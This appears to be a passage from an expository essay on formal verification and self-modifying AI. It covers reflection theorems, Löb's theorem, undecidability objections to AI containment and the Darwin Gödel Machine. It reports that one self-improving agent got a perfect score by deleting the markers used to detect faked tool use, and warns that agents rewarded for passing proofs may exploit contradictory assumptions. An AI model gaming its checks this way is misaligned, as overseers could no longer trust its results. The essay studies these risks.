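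1. An earlier soundness theorem, which Kumar had proved with other colleagues, shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. A model is a collection of objects that the sentences can be about.
2. The software constructs one particular model and proves that φ is true in it exactly when φ holds in outer HOL. It starts with the smallest parts of φ and works up to the whole sentence.

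The method also works for false sentences. For 0 = S0, it gives the theorem that if inner HOL proves 0 = S0, then 0 = S0, which means that inner HOL is consistent. HOL can't prove this on its own, so the theorems need an extra assumption, the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an infinite size, larger than that of the whole numbers, that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. A collection of this size can serve as a universe of sets and so provide a model of HOL. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had previously assumed a model of set theory directly, and the cardinal is a simpler assumption that implies it.

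Outer HOL always has to assume one more such cardinal than inner HOL. This is a problem for a system that replaces itself repeatedly. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. The designers need to justify the logic of the replacement mechanism only once if every update must leave that mechanism unchanged, but if updates may change it, each version has to rely on a proof about a successor that will itself rely on proofs.

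Their solution is called *model polymorphism*. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and all the later versions it permits behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system installs a version v only if it has a proof in inner HOL that

for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).

The designers can show that the first version, v₀, meets the same standard:

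1. They verify v₀ apart from its replacement mechanism, which gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates if every version v that it installs is safe for t updates.
3. v₀ installs v only with the required proof. The reflection theorem then gives C(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) for every t.
4. From steps 2 and 3, C(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀). Together with step 1, this gives C(t) → Safe(t, v₀) for every t.

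Relying on a proof uses up one cardinal, but each update also leaves one fewer to cover, so the same standard works in every generation. This is the idea behind Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, where κ counted the remaining steps. The result also covers an endless series of updates, because if some version ever overwrote the file, it would do so after a finite number of them.

The designers still have to assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that if a Mahlo cardinal exists, one can construct a model of HOL where this is true. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal is a much stronger assumption, and no experiment on an operating system could test it, though it is not an unusual assumption in set theory.

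The software that proves the reflection theorems runs, and has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. But Fallenstein and Kumar left building the operating system, or any other self-modifying program, to future research. They also suggested a version of HOL that would accept a new checker if somebody proved it sound. Unlike Milawa's rule, this would allow a new checker that can prove more than the old one.

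### Löb's theorem as a program

The proof assistants Agda, Lean and Rocq are based on type theory, in which a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type. For example, a proof of A → B is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If □X is the type of source code for programs of type X, a proof of □X → X is a program that takes such source code and returns a value of type X. The obvious candidate is an interpreter, which runs the code it receives.

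Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, wrote Löb's theorem as a program in Agda. Suppose that we have a program f of type □X → X, and want a program of type X:

1. Define a type H that is equivalent to □H → X, using the same method as for programs that print their own source code. H corresponds to the sentence Ψ in the ordinary proof.
2. Write a program h that takes the source code s of any program of type H. It puts together the source code for "run s on its own source code", which is code for a program of type X, and gives it to f. So h has type □H → X, which makes it a program of type H.
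3. Run h on its own source code. The result has type X.

If we call this result x, then x = f(source code of x). If f were an interpreter, it would run the code for x, which would call f again, and the program would never stop. So f can't be an interpreter in a language where every program stops. Gross and colleagues prove that a language of the kind they describe has no program that interprets code of every type. With such an interpreter, Löb's theorem would produce a program of the empty type, which amounts to a proof of a contradiction. The language Fω has a self-interpreter, but it represents types differently, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

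Their shortest formalization of Löb's theorem is 12 lines long because it adds the theorem to a small language as a basic rule and shows that this is consistent. Another version, about a hundred lines long, derives the theorem from a ready-made self-referential type. A third constructs that type from an operation that turns a program into its own source code. They left it to others to construct the type without this operation. They also defined FairBot in Agda but did not program the proof search it would need to play a game.

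These programs do not make the proof for PA any less laborious. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) looked for a shortcut based on the axiom that PA can represent every function on the whole numbers. They quickly obtained a formula that PA proves about φ exactly when PA proves φ. This formula is enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem but not for Löb's theorem, which also requires PA itself to prove facts about the formula, such as D3.

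### If it holds later, it holds now

Many useful programs, including reactor controllers, are supposed to run forever. Guarded recursion is a way to define such programs safely, and it uses a rule of the same form as Löb's theorem. Let ▷A, read "later A", be the type of things of type A that become available one step from now. The rule is:

From a program of type ▷A → A, obtain a program of type A.

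For example, an endless stream of numbers consists of one number now and the rest of the stream later. A program that takes a stream s, available later, and returns "1, followed by s" has type ▷Stream → Stream, so the rule gives the stream 1, 1, 1, … A program that returned s itself would not have this type, because s is not available yet. By rejecting such programs, the language ensures that each number in the stream arrives after a finite time.

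The same rule works for proofs about programs. Let P be "the controller keeps the core cool for all the remaining steps". When n steps remain, ▷P means that P holds whenever fewer than n remain. When none remain, ▷P is automatically true. Suppose we can prove ▷P → P by checking that the controller's current action is safe and leaves it ready for the next step. Then P holds with no steps left, so it holds with one, then with two, and so on. In a talk on Löb's theorem, Bailitis describes this use in program verification as assuming that a property holds at a lower "step index". Modal agents' moves were calculated in a similar way, since □φ was true at a level if φ was true at all lower levels.

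However, guarded recursion does not let a controller trust its own theory. ▷P means that P holds for the same controller with less time left, whereas □φ means that φ has a proof. If P holds with n steps left, it also holds with fewer, so P → ▷P is always true, but φ → □φ can fail because a true sentence may have no proof. Someone also has to prove ▷P → P for each controller by examining what it does. This is possible when we know its program and can state in advance why every action is safe. If the controller may take any action that it proves safe, checking its current action still requires the soundness schema.

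Without the guard, a program of this form can be useful but may never finish. In *From Löb's Theorem to Spreadsheet Evaluation*, Piponi (2006) read the theorem as the type of a program in Haskell and used that program to evaluate spreadsheets. Each cell contains a formula that may refer to the finished spreadsheet, which the program returns. If A is 5 and B is twice A, B becomes 10. But if a cell contains "this cell plus one", the calculation never finishes.

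### Who will write the proofs?

A proof assistant can check a proof regardless of where it came from, so nobody has to trust the program that found it. In 1995 Harrison recommended letting other programs, such as the algebra system Maple, find answers for HOL to check. AI systems can now find long proofs for a proof assistant to check. For example, they wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code in 2026.

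A checked proof still depends on the checker. Harrison quotes a 1991 British military standard that recommended checking finished proofs with a separate program, simple enough to fit on perhaps ten pages. Computational reflection makes this harder because it is difficult to use verified shortcuts and still write out every basic step. In a May 1995 email, Harrison added that reflection usually makes the computer program part of the logic's definition, whereas a system with a few fixed rules has a simple description that people can examine.

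The proof also depends on its assumptions. A theorem that a system is safe under certain conditions is worthless if the conditions contradict one another, because anything can be proved from them. Such a proof still passes the checker, so if developers reward an AI for every proof that passes, it may learn to exploit contradictions in the assumptions.

Above all, somebody has to decide what to prove. A system that deletes a file meets the requirement never to overwrite it, and a controller that never starts a reactor meets the requirement that the core never overheat. Designers can rule out these cases by adding requirements, but the proof assistant cannot check whether the list is complete, and even a correct proof can be useless if a requirement is missing.

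In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and co-authors proposed applying this kind of verification to AI systems that act in the world. Their plan needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. ARIA, a British government research agency, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this approach.

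The most serious objection concerns the world model. Engineers can describe a chip almost completely, but nobody has a comparable description of a city or a human body. Even a model of a small piece of hardware, such as Bird and Layzell's circuit, can omit something important. A cautious designer could use a model that allows for many possibilities and prove only an upper limit on the probability of harm. But allowing for more possibilities may raise this limit, perhaps until it is too high to justify using the AI.

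Self-replacement makes a mistake in the specification harder to correct. Under Fallenstein and Kumar's scheme, every new version must come with a proof of the same safety statement. If that statement permits deleting the file, the scheme will accept a version that deletes it and reject a corrected version that lacks the required proof.

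## Do undecidability and current AI practice defeat the case for logic?

A designer with a complete specification still needs a way to tell whether a program meets it. Several papers claim that computability theory rules this out for advanced AI. Other critics point out that AI systems already improve their own code without proving anything. If either objection held in full, research on proofs about AI would be pointless.

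### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers only properties of behaviour, so it does not apply to "has at most 100 lines of code", which a program can check by counting.

The proof uses Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops on w. Suppose that a checker could tell whether any given program is safe. A program that runs forever without doing anything is presumably safe, so let U be some unsafe program. For any M and w, we can write a new program N:

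1. N first runs M on w and keeps the result to itself.
2. If M stops, N then does whatever U does.

N is unsafe exactly when M stops on w. Running the checker on N would therefore decide whether M stops on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w. If running forever counts as unsafe, the same construction works with a safe program in place of U.

It is easier to confirm that a program is unsafe than that it is safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) defines a program as safe if it commits no violation on any input within any number of steps. A search through all inputs and step counts will find a violation if there is one, but otherwise it never ends. On the four-grade scale, safety is limit-computable. A search for a proof of safety in a given theory can end with a definite yes, but some safe programs have no proof in that theory.

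### The containment argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the construction to AI. Its version of N runs M and then a procedure that harms humans, so no program can decide in general whether another program will do harm. The paper defines containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and letting it run otherwise. To extend the result from arbitrary programs to a single superintelligence, the paper assumes that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

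The theorem relies on a very demanding definition of containment. A guard that stopped every harmful program but also a few harmless ones would prevent all harm and still not satisfy the definition. The theorem rules out a guard that stops every harmful program and no harmless ones, but it does not rule out a guard that runs a program only when given a proof that the program is safe. Such a guard will turn away some safe programs, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents this limit as a separate theorem.

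Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling programs, but consider such restrictions useless for a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from Rice's theorem. They also conclude that, at best, we will have to accept a small but positive error rate when we judge whether a machine is harmful. That holds for a method that has to judge every program, but not necessarily for a single program with a correct proof.

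The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply within weeks, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply points out that designers study particular programs and can write them to be easy to verify. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also argued that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, yet nobody calls people unpredictable in principle for that reason. CSER conceded that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and considered this a serious source of risk.

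The point about subroutines is weaker for AI agents that write and run code. Even so, we can prove some properties of a machine that runs arbitrary code. Suppose a computer runs every program in an isolated part of its memory, with no connection to the reactor's valves. A proof about the isolating software can establish that no program run there will ever open a valve. The property is then trivial in Rice's sense, because every program run there has it. But the proof covers only the channels in its model, and the circuit that became a radio used a channel nobody had thought of. A program's output might also persuade someone to open the valve.

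*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* discusses the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face and likewise treats the sandbox in that incident as a particular program that somebody could try to prove something about. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents its own impossibility result, then recommends designs that attach a short, checkable proof to each output. Similarly, a parent agent could check its child's proofs one at a time.

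*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. But undecidability is a property of infinite families of questions. Whether one program does harm on one input has a definite answer, even if nobody finds it.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) claims a more interesting limit, that no system can be at once accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner when judging whether programs do harm. The difficulty arises with a program X that asks the judge whether X itself is harmful. X does harm if the judge answers "harmless", and stops harmlessly if the judge answers "harmful". An accurate judge can give neither answer, so X never does harm, provided that the judge does none while it runs. People who trust the judge's accuracy can work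 out that X is harmless, but if the judge said so, X would do harm. X is closely related to Gödel's sentence and AntiBot, and is just as contrived. The judge fails to match people on X, but it might still give an answer for every program that anyone wants to use.

### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems from parts and operations with proven properties, so that the guarantee comes from the architecture. They assume a *judge function*, a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable.

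A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its inputs have L bits, a program can run it on all 2ᴸ of them and pass every result to the judge. This makes the question decidable, but inputs of 100 eight-bit characters give more than 10²⁴⁰ cases. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. The system runs the network, passes the output to the judge, and substitutes an approved default if the judge rejects it. The system's outputs are then all acceptable to the judge, and nobody has to verify the network.

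This guarantee fails when a language model runs in a loop inside an agent. The loop may run indefinitely, and a judge that sees one output at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. An earlier preprint by the same group, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), suggests adding a step counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Specialists could examine each final state if there were only about 32.

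The title of the 2025 paper overstates the case, because halting alone doesn't make safety decidable. For example, a program could take a number n, run some machine M for n steps, and give a forbidden output if M has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it gives the forbidden output on some input exactly when M eventually stops, so deciding whether such programs are safe means solving the halting problem. The inputs also need a size limit, as they have in Melo and colleagues' neural network example.

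Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable system is not necessarily aligned, and that defining the judge function is the main practical difficulty. For the reactor controller, the judge function would have to identify which valve settings overheat the core, which requires an accurate model of the reactor. The halting guarantee provided by the counter also doesn't extend to successors, so the tiling problem returns if the controller starts another program before its time runs out.

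### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the 2026 preprint

Real computers are finite, and one might hope to escape undecidability that way. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finiteness does not help. His main tool is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as a network of computers and the links that connect them. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure:

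1. For any machine M, we can write a sentence φ that describes a complete run of M. It describes a finite grid of times and memory cells, the starting position, the rule for each step, and a time at which M halts.
2. φ is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts.
3. So ¬φ is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever.
4. If a program could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, we could run it alongside M. Sooner or later, either M would halt or ¬φ would appear in the list. We could then decide whether M halts, which is impossible.

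Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a program can check any one finite system exhaustively, but that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible hardware. This is correct as a claim about all safety properties at once, but, as with Rice's theorem, individual statements may still have proofs. For example, programmers have proved that certain sorting programs work on lists of every finite length without needing a method that settles every other statement.

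He also argues that checking even one finite system is intractable in the worst case, and that no method faster than exponential time exists if P ≠ PSPACE (that is, if some problems solvable with polynomial memory need more than polynomial time). The last claim does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The worst case can also be a poor guide to how hard a particular design is to check. Deciding theorems of provability logic is PSPACE-complete, but computing the outcome of a match between two modal agents takes polynomial time.

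The second half of the preprint is about self-modification. Let Φ be an update rule that turns every program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The proof assumes that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, so the theorem does not apply if designers restrict Φ to updates that preserve safety. He acknowledges this when he discusses ways of containing an AI.

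He then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even if we know that the present one is. This does not follow from the theorem, and his own example refutes it. In the example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the update produces a program that answers at most the input 0. Every updated program is therefore unsafe, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is never wrong. The only undecidable question in the example is whether the *present* program is safe, and Rice's theorem already shows that this is undecidable.

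The preprint's central claim is that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety. Here is a counterexample that satisfies all the assumptions, with the same meaning of "safe":

- The update first runs the old program on the input 0. If the answer is 0, the new program never answers anything.
- Otherwise, the new program adds 1 to every answer of the old one.

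This rule turns the safe program that always answers 0 into an unsafe one, as the theorem requires. But a system that starts by always answering 1 switches to always answering 2, then 3, and so on without end, and a short induction proves that every version is safe.

Gumbau Mezquita further argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and so just as hard to verify. But a simple supervisor can check proofs about a far more powerful system, as Milawa's first checker did. The preprint's argument against weak supervisors covers only those that observe finitely many behaviours, whereas a proof can use the program's code. For example, we can tell from the instruction "return twice the input" that every whole-number input gives an even output, without running the program.

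### Rewriting by proof and rewriting by test

The other objection is based on current AI practice. Years before MIRI's paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-improving AI that relies entirely on proofs. His *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, all its initial code and a utility function, which measures how well it is doing. When the searcher proves that a rewrite of its code is useful, the machine carries it out, even if the rewrite replaces the searcher.

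According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), such a rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by continuing to look for a better one. This optimality is relative to the axioms, since the machine won't make even an excellent rewrite if it can't prove the benefit from them. The paper also claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find one either. They certainly won't find a proof from the same axioms, but they could adopt stronger axioms or test a rewrite without a proof.

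A Gödel machine also runs into the Löbian obstacle if the new version will itself act on proofs. On the four-grade scale, the design is computable in the sense that a program can carry out each step of the search. But the search may never produce a useful rewrite, and nobody has made it feasible for realistic tasks.

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proofs with tests. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to a program are beneficial. Their system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit software:

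1. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one.
2. It picks an agent from the archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few descendants so far.
3. That agent proposes a change to its own code, based on tasks at which it failed.
4. The system runs the new agent on a benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so all the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for editing files. Weaker agents remain in the archive because a later improvement may build on them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from Schmidhuber's group, rates agents by their descendants' scores, because an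 agent's own score was a poor predictor of how well its descendants would do.

These results support the critics who in 2013 expected AI to improve itself without a solution to the Löbian obstacle. They provide much less support for the idea that testing can replace proof where safety is concerned. Even a measured improvement in average performance can be due to luck. Suppose 80 agents all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts a separate random sample of 200 tasks. The best of them will typically score nearly 59%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains are too large to explain this way, but luck may explain small gains from one version to the next.

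A benchmark also measures only what its designers thought to measure. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from pretending to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect this. The researchers noticed because they could compare the agent's code with its score.

In a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita rightly points out that a system that changes after every round of tests could pass every test without any version being safe. Suppose round t covers the inputs from 0 to t. Version t could behave correctly on all of these inputs and wrongly on every larger one. Nothing suggests that such a system would arise by accident, but no list of test results can exclude it. He also points out that if a new version starts to act before its tests are complete, for a time nobody knows whether it is safe.

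The case for proof is strongest for irreversible changes and weaker where designers can try a change in isolation and undo it. The Darwin Gödel Machine can recover from mistakes because its agents run in a sandbox and its archive preserves earlier versions. If a change to a reactor controller causes a meltdown, restoring the earlier version will not repair the core.

### How outsiders judged the research

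In a later debate about MIRI's research, the machine learning graduate student who had proposed martingales in 2013 argued that MIRI had oversold Christiano's probabilistic reflection principle. Humans predict their own behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and engineers routinely prove facts about programs despite Rice's. He suggested that an AI could restrict itself to changes that are easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every way a new decision rule might lead from one group to another. It could then check with a simple finite calculation whether the rule can ever lead to a bad group.

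A specialist in programming languages objected that Rice's theorem constantly causes trouble in that field, and that researchers deal with it by designing languages and analyses in which undecidable cases cannot arise, which excludes some programs. Fallenstein agreed that useful classes of programs are verifiable but said undecidability had never been the problem. The student's finite calculation requires an AI to analyse each new decision rule in detail, and the first AI in a long series cannot do that for the millionth AI's rule. It would need a general reason to trust its successors, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

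Another participant tested this with an example. A robot arm in a closed box bakes cakes, and the box also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action that might press the button. The module can let the AI replace a slow sorting procedure in its own code with a faster one, given a proof that both always produce the same result. The AI could even replace its whole planner, as long as the old module still checks every action. The obstacle appears only when the AI tries to replace the safety module with one that can approve actions the old module could not have assessed. Much self-improvement can therefore go ahead without a solution to this obstacle, but safety depends on the part that cannot.

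Christiano took a position between the two sides. He thought that nobody yet had a formal framework for the ordinary reasoning "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", and that one was worth looking for even if humans manage without it. He called his own contribution plausibly but not obviously significant. A sceptic observed that experts in AI and verification had mostly ignored the Löbian obstacle, and thought the most likely explanation was that MIRI had overestimated its importance. The defenders answered that MIRI had not yet published on it in journals, and that new theory often takes a decade or two to find a use.

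In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, made a more formal assessment, asking its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it valued MIRI's role in drawing attention to the subject. A year later it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, in part because a respected machine-learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction paper very positively.

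Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that he doubted early advanced AI systems would resemble the agents in MIRI's theories, and noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI argued for its approach. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to learn from humans how to reason, but still wanted some people to pursue MIRI's approach. MIRI usually defended its theories by saying that they were meant to make researchers less confused about reasoning, and that nobody planned to install a logical inductor in an AI. This defence answers the complaint that the algorithms are too slow, but it also makes the research harder to evaluate, because there is no agreed way to measure confusion.

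### What MIRI did next, and who does the work now

In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep much of its new research private, and in 2020 it reported that the main private projects had not worked out as hoped. In 2024 it made public communication and AI policy its priorities because it no longer expected technical research to solve alignment in time. Its group for theoretical research on agents left the same year. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, once two of the main advocates of the logical approach, now campaign for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

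The research has continued elsewhere, in several small groups. Demski still works on tiling and has advertised for collaborators. Wyeth, Hutter and others develop reflective oracles within game theory and the theory of universal agents. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that read each other's code. The Alignment Research Center has moved furthest from logic and towards real neural networks. Public money has gone mainly to verification. The British agency ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, without first requiring a solution to the Löbian obstacle.
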